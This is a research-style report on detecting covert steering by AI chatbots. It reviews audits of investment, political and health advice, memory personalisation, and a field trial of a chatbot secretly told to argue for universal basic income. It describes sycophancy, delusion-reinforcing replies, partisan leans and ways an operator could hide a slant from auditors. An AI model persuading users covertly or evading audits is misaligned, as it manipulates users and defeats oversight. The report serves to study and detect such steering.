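Every warning came before the conversation, so timing doesn't explain these differences. But timing may help explain why noticing the bias made so little difference in the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, since some participants may have become suspicious only near the end, or when the researchers asked. Late knowledge also had a limited effect on the book buyers. When they were told which books were sponsored after they had chosen one, the share who kept their book instead of taking the dollar fell by only about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups.

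Telling people which way the chatbot would steer them does not seem to matter much either, since the general warning by Orchinik and Rand worked about as well as the one that gave the direction. The successful political warnings all gave readers a reason to resist, either that the chatbot might be trying to persuade them or that it favoured the other side. The unsuccessful ones said only that it was an AI or that AI can be biased.

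Knowing that the chatbot would promote certain titles made no difference to the book buyers. In the index-fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, telling investors that the chatbot belonged to their bank made no difference either. These results probably differ from those of the political experiments because the decisions were of a different kind. In the political experiments, people had stated an opinion a few minutes earlier and only had to repeat it to resist. The book buyers had no earlier choice to return to and no particular reason to avoid sponsored books, which were as good as the rest.

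In the book conversations, caveats and flat descriptions of the other books were the strongest predictors of someone choosing a sponsored one. A "Sponsored" label draws attention to the promoted book, but it doesn't restore what the chatbot left out about the others or make them sound more interesting.

People's ratings may also be easier to change than their choices. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that in earlier studies, disclosure changed people's judgements of AI-written content more readily than what they selected or shared. People who have just read a warning may also want to look independent, which they can do on an opinion scale without giving anything up.

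People asking about an unfamiliar symptom or choosing a first pension fund have few firm views on the subject, so they are probably more like the book buyers than the voters. If so, the political results overstate how much a warning would help them. None of the warning experiments in the table tested medical or savings advice.

An operator that is secretly steering people won't show them its instructions, so in practice a warning has to come from someone else and work even if its writer doesn't know which way the advice is slanted. The general warning that Orchinik and Rand tested meets both conditions. But participants read it once, just before a single conversation, and people might soon stop reading a notice that appeared above every chat. Such a warning could also make people discount good advice. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, but they did not test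 whether people who saw the warning still accepted an accurate answer from a chatbot that was not steering them.

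## Audits that put the same questions to AI systems many times

Even a user who has been warned about hidden influence sees only one answer at a time. An auditor can put the same question to a chatbot thousands of times and count how often it favours each option, so a slant too small for any user to notice can show up in the totals.

Suppose a chatbot recommends funds A and B equally often, and then an update makes it recommend A in 55% of its answers. A user who gets one recommendation for A learns almost nothing about whether the chatbot is slanted, because the slanted version recommends A only 1.1 times as often as the balanced one (0.55 ÷ 0.50). A user who first thought there was a 50% chance of a slant should now put it at about 52%.

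An auditor who can question both versions needs enough answers for the 5-point gap to stand out from chance. The usual formula for the number of answers from each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of answers that favour A. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With shares of 0.50 and 0.55, the auditor needs 7.84 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,560, answers from each version. Halving the gap between the shares roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. Detecting a shift of 10 points takes about 380 answers per version, and detecting a shift of one point takes about 39,000.

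Audits of this size are affordable. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) sent 77,014 requests to seven AI models for $161. At that price, the 3,120 answers about the two funds would cost less than $7. But the models in that study replied with a single number. Longer answers cost more, and someone has to decide which option each one favours.

The formula also assumes that every answer is a separate piece of evidence. But 1,560 answers about two funds are strong evidence about those funds and weak evidence about pensions. For *AI conversation audit*, Scherr (2026) generated 1,320 health answers on 11 topics. Answers on the same topic tended to be similar, and Scherr calculated that all 1,320 were worth only about 29 to 163 independent answers, depending on the measure. Adding topics would have helped more than asking the same questions more times.

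### What each kind of audit isolates

Exact repetition is the starting point for every other test, because it shows how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.

| What the auditor does | What a difference shows | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the question exactly | Random variation | A steady answer can still be slanted |
| Rewords the question | Sensitivity to phrasing | The new wording may ask for something slightly different |
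| Changes one detail about the asker | The effect of that detail | The detail may be a good reason for different advice |
| Asks mirrored questions from opposing sides | Unequal treatment | The two sides' cases may not be equally strong |
| Repeats the questions for months | A change in the system or in the news | Only some questions have answers that should stay the same |

An auditor also has to distinguish between inconsistency, factual error and slant. If fund B has lower fees than fund A, but a chatbot asked 100 times which is cheaper names A 30 times, the chatbot is inconsistent and often wrong, but not necessarily slanted. To test for slant, the auditor can swap the two funds' fees and ask another 100 times. If the chatbot now wrongly names B 30 times, its errors favour neither fund, but if it names B only twice, they favour A. A chatbot can also be slanted when its answers are consistent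 and accurate, for example if it always leaves out A's high fee.

Checking only the facts in an AI system's advice can miss a slant. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026), models chose between a safe and a risky asset after viewing irrelevant images, and separately estimated the probability that the risky asset was good. Positive images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but barely changed the estimates. *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (2026) shows a similar weakness in comparing answers with a reference policy, because a recommendation can agree with the policy and still break constraints the adviser had to respect.

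### Investment advice

Advice about how much to hold in stocks is unusually easy to audit because the answer is a number. Bakshi and colleagues used a survey in which American households answered the same question in 2007 and 2009 about how much financial risk they were willing to take. Among households where the same person answered both times, 41% chose a different answer in 2009. The researchers gave the models facts from 2007 about 800 households, such as age, income and wealth, with either the 2007 or the 2009 answer about risk.

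When the models in this test, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, were given exactly the same prompt again, the share of stocks they recommended moved by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model. Changing which of four statements about risk the client ticked moved it by 10.5 to 16.3 points on average, and by 24 to 35 points in households whose answer had changed. Three rewritten prompts gave much the same result.

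Some of that movement is proper, since a cautious client should get cautious advice. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues treated the answer as an imperfect measurement of the client's attitude:

share of a change to act on = (ρ − R²) ÷ (1 − R²)

The calculation uses the correlation between people's answers at the two dates (ρ = 0.47) and the share of the variation in answers that the other facts predict (R² = 0.21). It gives 0.33, so an adviser should treat a one-step change in the answer as a change of a third of a step in attitude. By this standard, the models reacted 2.4 to 3.3 times as strongly as they should have.

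That conclusion is less certain than the raw differences. The financial crisis came between the two surveys, so some people's attitudes had probably changed, which would make their answers look less reliable than they were. If the answers were in fact much more reliable, with a ρ of 0.8, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be close to the standard and the other six models would react 1.3 to 1.5 times too strongly. The calculation also assumes that a model told "this answer is very reliable" responds as it would to a client's true attitude.

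Clients can't see this instability, although it doesn't favour any product. Advice to younger people was the least stable, moving by an average of 20.4 points for households under 40 and 10.0 points for those aged 60 and over. In a scripted test, a one-step change in a client's answer normally moved the advice by 33.5 points, but by only 1.9 points if the adviser asked about the change and the client said it was a mistake. Real clients may reply less clearly than the scripted ones.

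According to Bakshi and colleagues, Rumpf and co-authors (2026) found that a language model's advice responded about three times as strongly to stated risk tolerance as did advice from people, including professionals. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study also found substantial randomness in the model's recommendations. The Korean pension experiment also found a lot of variation between repeats. The newer audit may have found little variation because its models were better or because its task was simpler, since one percentage has less room to vary than a list of products.

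Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested which client details GPT models use when they recommend investments, without deciding which portfolio was right. They invented 1,000 clients whose characteristics were almost uncorrelated, to separate the effect of income from that of age, and had four GPT models choose among 20 products for them. They then fitted simpler statistical models to predict the recommendations. For most of the GPT models, stated risk tolerance accounted for 57–88% of the predictive weight and income for very little. GPT-5.4 used the client's details more evenly. Ross and Lo argue that no good rule for investing depends on a single input, whatever the ideal portfolio is.

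The advice may still have been good. Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* and judged them generally capable of suitable advice. But a crude rule that produces sensible portfolios for most people can still fail someone with unusual circumstances.

A slant can also depend on who is asking. Choukhmane and colleagues had about 1,000 Americans write their own requests for financial advice, and found that GPT-5.2 recommended more in shares to men than to women. They then took requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender and randomly added labels such as "I am a man". The gender labels accounted for about a third of the gap in diversified share funds, and differences in what men and women wrote accounted for the rest. Race labels left the recommendations essentially unchanged.

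An auditor who swapped only the label would therefore have missed two-thirds of the gap. That part may not count as slant, since women may have described more cautious aims. But real users' wording clearly matters, and questions written by researchers leave it out.

AI advice can vary more between models than between users. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a study by Ylva Baeckström and Roman Matkovskyy, who presented ten fictional wealthy clients to nine models and 190 professional advisers. Most of the models chose safer portfolios than the professionals, but some newer ones took more risk, and one GPT-5.2 setup closely matched the professionals overall. The most cautious setup would have turned £100,000 into about £189,100 after 20 years, against £230,700 for the average human recommendation. A typical 1% annual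 fee would have reduced the return from the human recommendation to about £190,300.

The professionals are not a neutral benchmark, because they tended to project their own investment preferences onto clients. An earlier draft of the study, Baeckström and Matkovskyy's *Financial advice behavior* (2025), reports that they answered in late 2019 and early 2020, so the study compares advice given several years apart.

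*One Advisor for the Whole World?* reports a similar result from 21 countries, each tested in its own language. The advice varied with the choice of model but was nearly the same in every country, even though the explanations mentioned local conditions. Someone who gets different portfolios from two chatbots can't tell from the difference which one is biased.

### Political answers

The largest political audit covered the 2024 US presidential election. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, with additions such as "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning". They put the questions to 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, puts the total at more than 16 million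 answers.

The researchers included questions whose answers should have stayed the same, such as a candidate's voting record before 2024, to separate changes in the models from changes in the news. Answers changed gradually and sometimes jumped. Some jumps coincided with announced updates, while others had no known explanation. The changes were often mild but persisted across questions. The researchers measured them by turning each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating the distance between lists. This method shows that an answer has changed, but not which candidate the change helps.

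Mentioning the asker's party or ethnicity changed every model's answers to some degree. In the first analysis, Gemini models were the most sensitive, followed by Claude and then GPT models. Some of these changes may be helpful tailoring, which the distance measure can't distinguish from slant.

The study also shows that an auditor can easily mistake inconsistency for a lean. Many models refused to predict the winner, so Cen and colleagues inferred predictions from other answers. As a simplified example, suppose a model predicts that 60% of Harris voters, 20% of Trump voters and 44% of all voters will give a certain answer in an exit poll. If x is Harris's share of the vote, then 60x + 20(1 − x) = 44, which gives x = 0.6. The real models' answers implied a Harris win on some exit-poll questions and a Trump win on others. An auditor who had used only one of these questions might have reported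 a hidden belief that one candidate would win, even though the same model's answers to other questions implied the opposite.

Cen and colleagues questioned the models through developer interfaces (APIs) rather than apps such as ChatGPT, because the apps limited the number of questions and it was hard to stop them from adapting to earlier chats. But most people use the apps, whose extra training, instructions and safeguards can make them behave differently. All 12 models date from before July 2024, so the study is now more useful for its method than for its findings about particular models.

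A Danish audit came closer to measuring influence on a vote because the researchers asked models for recommendations. Stephanie Brandl and colleagues built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a political questionnaire and asked models which party each voter should choose. They collected the data in February and March 2026 for the research brief *Who would ChatGPT vote for and why should we care?*. The University of Copenhagen reports that the models recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never gave the Conservative People's Party, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice.

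When the researchers had the models answer a questionnaire themselves, all of them scored in the centre or to the left of it. The recommendations don't fully fit that pattern, since Liberal Alliance is on the right. The models may have favoured parties with more distinctive positions, or parties that appear more often in their training text. Either tendency would still be a slant, but a questionnaire about a model's own views would not have predicted it.

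In 2023, TechSpot corrected its report on a study that found a left-wing bias in ChatGPT. The correction came after two Princeton computer scientists pointed out that the study relied on multiple-choice questions and had tested an outdated model that was not part of ChatGPT.

The Danish case also shows why auditors can disagree about what counts as neutral. A neutral chatbot might recommend every party equally often, in proportion to its votes, or according to how well it fits each voter. The third standard seems best for someone who wants help choosing, and auditors can apply it by building voter profiles from candidates' answers. But a voter can agree with one party on most questions and still prefer another because of a single issue, so the auditor has to decide how much that issue should count.

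Mirrored questions avoid part of this problem because they can be graded on equal treatment, without a correct answer. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The scores reflect how consistently, thoughtfully and impartially each model engages with prompts that express views from across the political spectrum. A model that defended one position at length and gave the opposing position a single sentence would score poorly. Anthropic has published the method and the test questions, so outsiders can repeat the test.

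A model with a high score of this kind can still be slanted. If 5 of 100 pairs of answers are unbalanced, the score is the same whether all five favour one party or the imbalances cancel out. A sycophantic chatbot could also score well by agreeing warmly with both sides, even though each user would get a one-sided answer. A model that treats two essays equally may still describe two candidates unfairly when a voter asks which one to choose.

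For the 2026 midterms, Anthropic also tested whether its models looked up current information. It wrote more than 200 questions about candidates, voting procedures and key races, each in three versions. Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. Searching can help a model find candidates who entered a race after its training ended, but the model can still repeat a slanted page, so these rates don't measure accuracy.

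### Health answers

Auditors of health advice can often check answers against medical guidelines, but the main recent audits measured errors or style more than slant. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked each of five chatbots 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated the answers, and HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) reports that they found 49.6% problematic, including 19.6% highly problematic.

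According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, the researchers designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or poor advice. Such questions are good for finding weaknesses but can't show how often users run into them, so the result doesn't mean that half of ordinary health answers are bad. The test is also poorly suited to detecting slant, because the chatbots' errors will tend to be in the direction the questions push. An auditor looking for slant would need questions that push in opposite directions, such as towards too much treatment and towards too little.

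The ranking of the chatbots is weak evidence too. ScienceAlert gives problematic rates of 58% for Grok, 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI. Each chatbot answered 50 questions, so those rates represent 29, 26 and 25 answers, and differences that small could easily be due to chance.

Scherr's audit tested whether a passing mention of a social media influencer changes AI answers to health questions. Each question had a neutral version and one with an added phrase about something the user had seen an influencer do. The audit covered GPT-4o, GPT-5.2-chat and the paid GPT-5.2-thinking. Mentioning an influencer made answers about 17 words longer on average and slightly harder to read. Length varied far more between models, averaging 227 words for GPT-4o and 423 for GPT-5.2-thinking.

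Scherr also had an AI classifier score the answers for six kinds of bias, and GPT-5.2-thinking scored as more biased than average on all six. These scores are hard to interpret because the classifier was probably responding to some general feature of the text. Length has little to do with religion, yet the scores for length bias and religion bias had a correlation of 0.86 within the same health topic, and most other pairs were even more strongly correlated. Scherr cautions that the scores don't confirm actual bias. The study also did not test whether the influencer remark changed the medical advice.

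The evaluation of ChatGPT Health gives better evidence that details can change health advice. Borderline cases mostly got less urgent advice when family or friends played down the symptoms. Because that change has a direction, it is closer to slant than the differences in style are. The evidence is weaker for the two users who got opposite advice about very similar descriptions of a brain haemorrhage. Without many repeats of each description, nobody can tell whether the small difference in wording mattered or whether the chatbot could have given either user either answer.

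### Can auditors catch covert steering?

Steering can influence people only by changing the answers they see. Outsiders who collect enough answers will therefore probably catch steering that affects most users for months, if it concerns a question that auditors think to ask. An auditor who knew which books were sponsored would need at most a few dozen conversations to detect a chatbot that recommended them as heavily as the persuading chatbot did in the book experiment.

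That condition is hard to meet. Salvi and colleagues had a baseline because their own software picked the sponsored books, and the Times reporters had one for Grok because its prompts were published. An outsider usually sees only the answers that may be steered and has to find something else to compare them with.

Auditors can compare a system's answers with those of the same underlying model without the operator's instructions, if the developer sells access to it. This can reveal what an operator such as a bank or pharmacy has added, but not a slant from training, which will be in both sets of answers. Auditors can also use a competitor's model for comparison, but models give different investment advice even without any known steering, so a difference between two of them is weak evidence of steering. The two models may also share a slant if they learned from similar text. Earlier answers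 from the same system are often the best comparison, but only if someone saved them. Cen and colleagues gave priority to broad coverage because nobody can collect a model's past answers after an election.

Tens of thousands of answers are too many for people to read, so auditors often use another AI model to judge them before they are counted. That model can make mistakes or have a slant of its own. When Ross and Lo asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro which of two explanations was better, the two models agreed moderately, with an average kappa of 0.44 to 0.58. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement. If two judges would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree 75% of the time.

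Random mistakes by a judge make a slant harder to detect. If the judge misreads 20% of answers, a true shift from 50% to 55% looks like a shift from 50% to 53%, and the auditor needs about 4,350 answers from each version instead of 1,560. If the judge has its own lean, more answers won't remove it. That lean matters much more when the auditor wants to know whether a single chatbot is neutral than when the auditor compares two versions of a chatbot, since it affects both versions about equally.

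A slant is hardest to find when it appears only for some users. Suppose an operator steers only people over 60 who ask about pensions, raising recommendations of fund A from 50% to 75% for that group. If questions from this group make up 2% of an auditor's test, recommendations across the whole test rise only from 50% to 50.5%, and the auditor would need about 157,000 answers from each version of the system to detect the shift. An auditor who guessed the right group and tested only its questions would need about 55 answers from each version.

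Automated requests cost so little that money is not the main obstacle, even for audits that repeat the same questions many times. But an operator may steer the chatbot's answers only in its app, where the auditor needs accounts and faces usage limits. The operator might also recognise hundreds of new accounts asking nearly identical questions and give them unsteered answers. If the slant depends on what the chatbot has stored about a user, a new account won't trigger it.

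## Audits and trials of answers personalised to the user

In most large audits, including the election audit by Cen and colleagues, auditors question AI models through a developer interface (API) instead of the apps most people use. The apps add the company's instructions, safety filters, web search and often a memory of earlier conversations. Auditors usually can't recreate these additions because the companies don't publish them in full.

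*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared how ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 behaved through the API and in the ordinary chat window. Each conversation began with one of the same 14 opening messages, on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur. Another AI model played the user for 20 turns, and two research assistants graded the replies. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour, such as sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the chat window, where it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5's behaviour differed much less between the two, and in the opposite direction.

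An auditor therefore can't correct API results by a fixed amount. One version's behaviour also reversed completely between tests two months apart. The researchers had good reason to expect the API results to match ChatGPT's, because OpenAI's documentation describes these API versions as a way to test how the models behave in ChatGPT.

In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) sent 50 real patients' questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, three times through the API and three times through ChatGPT. Answers from the two routes differed clearly in length, formatting and the number of follow-up questions, though several of these differences reversed from one model to the other. The medical content differed much less. Of all the medical concepts in either of two GPT-5.3 answers, an average of 65% appeared in both when the answers came by the same route, and 62% when they came by different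 routes. Web sources varied more. Two GPT-5.4 answers had 17–18% of their pages in common when they came by the same route and 11% when they came by different routes.

These results are fairly reassuring about API audits of medical content, but both studies excluded memory. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) included it by having 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste questions into their own accounts. Tesla appeared in 93% of the API answers to a request for five companies to recommend, but in only 35% of the answers from users' accounts. Memory may explain some of that gap, but so may other differences between an API and a consumer product.

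### Switching memory on and off

The Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton isolated the effect of memory by changing only that setting. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the midterm elections, it recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants first told the researchers their party, ideology and voting intention. The researchers didn't give this information to ChatGPT, though its memory may have contained some of it from earlier conversations.

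Participants then installed a browser extension that sent political questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice, such as whom to choose in the Texas Senate race if the cost of living matters most. The extension sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off.

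Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They received all four answers to a question together, in random order, and were not told which had used memory. A judge's own political lean would affect ratings of answers with and without memory, so it would largely cancel out in the comparison. It would be a worse problem if an answer revealed that it had used memory, for example by mentioning the user's union job, because a judge might count that mention as a Democratic slant.

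Because ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing has changed, the researchers subtracted this ordinary variation. Suppose the two answers with memory score 0 and 0, and the two without score −1 and −2:

- **Between settings:** comparing each answer with memory to each answer without gives gaps of 1, 2, 1 and 2, an average of 1.5.
- **Within settings:** the gap is 0 between the two answers with memory and 1 between the two without, an average of 0.5.
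- **Memory effect:** 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0.

If memory made no difference, the first two averages would be equal over many questions and the effect would be zero. The project's summary describes a slightly different baseline, which uses only the gap between the two answers without memory. In this example, that would give an effect of 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The two methods should give similar results unless memory also makes the answers more or less variable.

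### A small lean towards the user's own party

On average, answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 standard deviations (roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale) more than ordinary variation would explain. The difference was largest for questions about news. Chance alone would produce a result this large less than once in 1,000 studies.

That figure shows that memory changes the slant but not in which direction, so the researchers also compared the answers with each participant's party. Turning memory on moved answers towards the participant's own side by 0.10 SD, or about 0.08 points. The evidence for this shift is weaker, because the project reports only that the result would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. That is compatible with a true shift anywhere from just above zero to almost 0.2 SD.

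A small average can hide larger changes that mostly cancel out. If memory moved 55 of 100 answers one point towards the user's party and 45 one point away from it, the average shift towards the user's party would be 0.1 points. The project published two examples of large changes. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with it. The answer with memory recommended the Democratic candidate. The project has not said how common changes this large were.

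The judges found outright recommendations in only two of 576 answers to questions about voting. Both came with memory on, but this is weak evidence that memory causes them, because two recommendations would fairly often fall in the same half of the answers by chance. Answers with memory were also 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and think the slant comes mainly from what the answers emphasise.

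A user would find this very hard to notice. To detect a lean of 0.10 SD in their own account, they would need about 1,570 answers in each setting by the usual sample-size formula, assuming the answers varied as much as those in the audit.

The results are preliminary, and the researchers say the numbers may change as they refine their methods. The 160 participants may not be typical users, because they had agreed to install an extension that used their ChatGPT accounts. Political scientists, rather than the participants, wrote the questions. The audit may also miss some personalisation, because a chatbot often has access to the user's name and approximate location even with memory off. Any lean that comes from these would appear in both settings.

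The cause of the lean is also unclear, but it could be sycophancy. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots with memory, found that turning memory on made their language more deferential and agreeable for users of all backgrounds. But those chatbots had instructions to use their memories to make replies engaging, and ChatGPT may work differently. The lean could also come from relevance. If ChatGPT remembers that someone depends on a public health programme, it may reasonably say more about the candidate who wants to expand the programme, and the judges would probably rate that answer as more Democratic.

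### Influence or reinforcement?

Hidden influence depends on what the person would otherwise have done. Suppose a wavering Democrat gets a slightly more Democratic answer because the AI remembers their politics, and then votes for the Democrat. If an answer without memory would have persuaded them to vote Republican, the lean changed their vote, even though a survey before and after the conversation would show no change.

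Answers that lean towards the user's own party might also raise turnout. The petition chatbots tested by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues similarly won signatures mainly from people who already supported the cause.

These effects might not show up in an election result. If the lean keeps 100 wavering Democrats and 100 wavering Republicans from switching parties, neither party gains votes overall, but the lean has changed how 200 people voted. A lean of 0.08 points is so small that it would probably change few votes. Nobody knows if it changes any, because the Princeton researchers measured the answers and not their effect on readers.

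### Telling the AI who is asking

Describing a user to the AI is cheaper than recruiting one. The LLM Election Observatory (Abazorius, 2026, *Q&A*) is a public dashboard run by Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III at MIT. Every few days during the 2026 campaign, the team asked several AI systems the same questions about subjects such as election certification, news coverage and predicted results. They tracked how the answers varied with the user's location, party and identity, much as Cen and colleagues had done for the 2024 election.

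Hsu reported in the New York Times in September 2026 (*Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*) that the team thought it was too early to draw definitive conclusions about bias or accuracy. The researchers were still working out how to analyse the data rigorously, but Berinsky said voters should be wary of treating AI as a neutral source.

The Princeton team cites the observatory as an example of audits that don't reflect how people use chatbots. Real users seldom open with "I am a Republican from Ohio", and the memory in a real account contains recipes and work emails as well as politics. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old, about things like films and restaurants. The recommendations tended to vary more between written profiles of invented users than between real users' accounts. If the same is true of politics, audits that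 state an identity will exaggerate how much answers depend on the user.

The observatory still has the advantage of following the same questions for months, so it can show when an answer changed. The Princeton data cover four days.

### Five days of personalised advice

Personalisation could also increase influence without changing the slant, if people trust a chatbot more once it seems to know them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. The topics included setting boundaries and showing appreciation. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots:

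- **No personalisation:** the chatbot knew nothing about the person and kept nothing from earlier days.
- **Memory:** each day the chatbot received a summary of all the earlier conversations.
- **Survey:** the chatbot received a profile based on a long questionnaire that the person had filled in before the study.

People rated the two personalised chatbots as much more personalised than the third, but did not feel closer to them or find them more competent or useful. Ratings of closeness, competence and usefulness rose over the five days in all three groups, so repeated use seems to matter more than personalisation.

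People were at first less receptive to advice from the personalised chatbots than from the one without personalisation. After the first session, their scores for taking up advice were 0.35 SD lower with the memory chatbot and 0.41 SD lower with the survey chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that already has information about the user may feel intrusive. This can't explain the result for the memory chatbot, because it had no information about users on the first day. The researchers also note that both personalised chatbots had extra instructions on how to personalise, which may have changed how they gave advice. Scores later rose faster in the survey group than in the group without personalisation, but they did not clearly rise faster in the memory group.

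The researchers tested over-reliance at the end with a different task. Participants had to come up with new uses for a household object, and believed that their bonus partly depended on giving plausible answers. Some of the AI's suggestions were impossible. Neither personalised group accepted more of these than the group without personalisation. The memory group accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions (0.17 SD), but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and could easily be due to chance.

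The number of personal details people revealed also grew faster with the memory chatbot, which would give a real product more to personalise with over time. After five days, people in the memory group and the group without personalisation felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Someone who asks fewer people has less to compare a slanted answer with. But every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show that the chatbots caused this drop.

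The trial is some evidence that personalisation does not make people much easier to influence. But it did not test slanted advice, and its chatbots had to stick to assigned topics and could use only what people had told them. A commercial chatbot may also infer things the user never mentioned.

### No comparable audits of health or money

No audit of health or financial advice appears to have switched memory on and off in real users' accounts. One reason is probably that the accounts contain medical and financial details that people don't want to share. Researchers can get such data, however. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined logs of about 180,000 ChatGPT conversations, many about health, from more than a thousand users in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, but it tested for privacy risks rather than slant.

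The closest evidence that memory changes health advice comes from *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress-management chatbot. One version remembered measurements from a wearable device and more often recommended exercises that calm the body, which may have been appropriate for people whose measurements showed physical stress. People noticed the memory and found the chatbot more personal, but did not rate its recommendations significantly better.

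This difficulty applies to audits of personalised health advice in general. If a chatbot remembers that someone takes a blood thinner, it should change its answer about ibuprofen. The Princeton method could show that memory changed the answer, but a clinician would have to decide whether the change was justified. Pu and colleagues mention a lawsuit over a change that, if it happened, was not justified. The suit alleges that ChatGPT tailored health answers to a user's religious identity and did not recommend immediate care for what turned out to be a blood clot in the lungs. The researchers say that outsiders currently have no way to test such cases at scale, and they want regulators to make companies give outsiders access that reproduces what consumers see.

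Bakshi and colleagues came closest to auditing personalised financial advice, but they described each client in the prompt instead of using real people's accounts. They have published their code and all the replies, so a regulator could run the same test on another adviser. Web search, which many consumer products use, may also change the result. When Ross and Lo let models search the web, the models' recommendations became more alike across clients.

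Memory could distort financial advice in ways that neither study would detect. *MemEvoBench* (2026) is a set of test scenarios. In one, a chatbot treats a person's past risk-taking as a fixed trait and recommends more risk than they can now afford. In another, a chatbot relies on an old financial profile after the user has had a baby and gone back to work. The scenarios are invented, so they don't show how often real savers get such advice.

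## Field experiments on covert persuasion in everyday use

Audits of real accounts can show that a chatbot's answers are slanted, but not whether the slant changes anyone's mind. To find that out, researchers have to control what a chatbot tells people who are using it for their own purposes. Velez and colleagues did this in the summer of 2026 with a chatbot that had secret instructions to argue about one economic policy.

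The researchers built a service that resembled ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with web search, a voice mode and a phone app. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. People who already used another AI could provide a document in which that AI described their preferences.

Participants spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot by doing paid tasks with it, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. In most survey experiments, by contrast, participants talk to a chatbot they have never used before.

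The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

- **Covert persuasion (1,422 people):** for eight weeks, the chatbot argued against the person's view whenever the subject arose naturally.
- **Ordinary chatbot (1,106 people):** the chatbot had no such instruction.
- **One open conversation (632 people):** people used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, and then a chatbot in the final survey openly argued against their view.

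The policy was universal basic income (UBI), regular cash payments to everyone without conditions. Velez and colleagues chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and because it relates to jobs, money and AI, which people often discuss with chatbots. The model's hidden instruction was to add one or two sentences arguing for UBI when a conversation already touched on such subjects. It could do this at most once per conversation and had to leave UBI out if there was no natural opening.

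### How often UBI came up

During the eight weeks, the researchers paid people $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, but let them choose the topics. They expected almost everyone in the covert group to come across UBI, but only a third had after five weeks.

For all three groups, the researchers then put an economic news story at the top of a daily digest and added suggestions for conversations about the economy. Exposure nearly doubled in the remaining three weeks, to 60% of the covert group. Reaching 60% at the earlier pace would have taken 11 more weeks. The other 40% never encountered UBI.

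UBI came up in about 3.4% of the covert group's 92,308 conversations, or roughly two conversations per person. The share was low partly because the chatbot mentioned UBI in only 11% of the conversations where a classifier found a possible opening. Some mentions were also too balanced to count as persuasion, especially when the chatbot was supposed to argue against UBI, because it often described the benefits first. On average, it argued its assigned side in only 1.2 conversations per person.

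Most other political subjects would have given it even fewer opportunities. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.7% for the war in Iran, 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

### Eight weeks compared with one conversation

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in views, in SD (95% confidence interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
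| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
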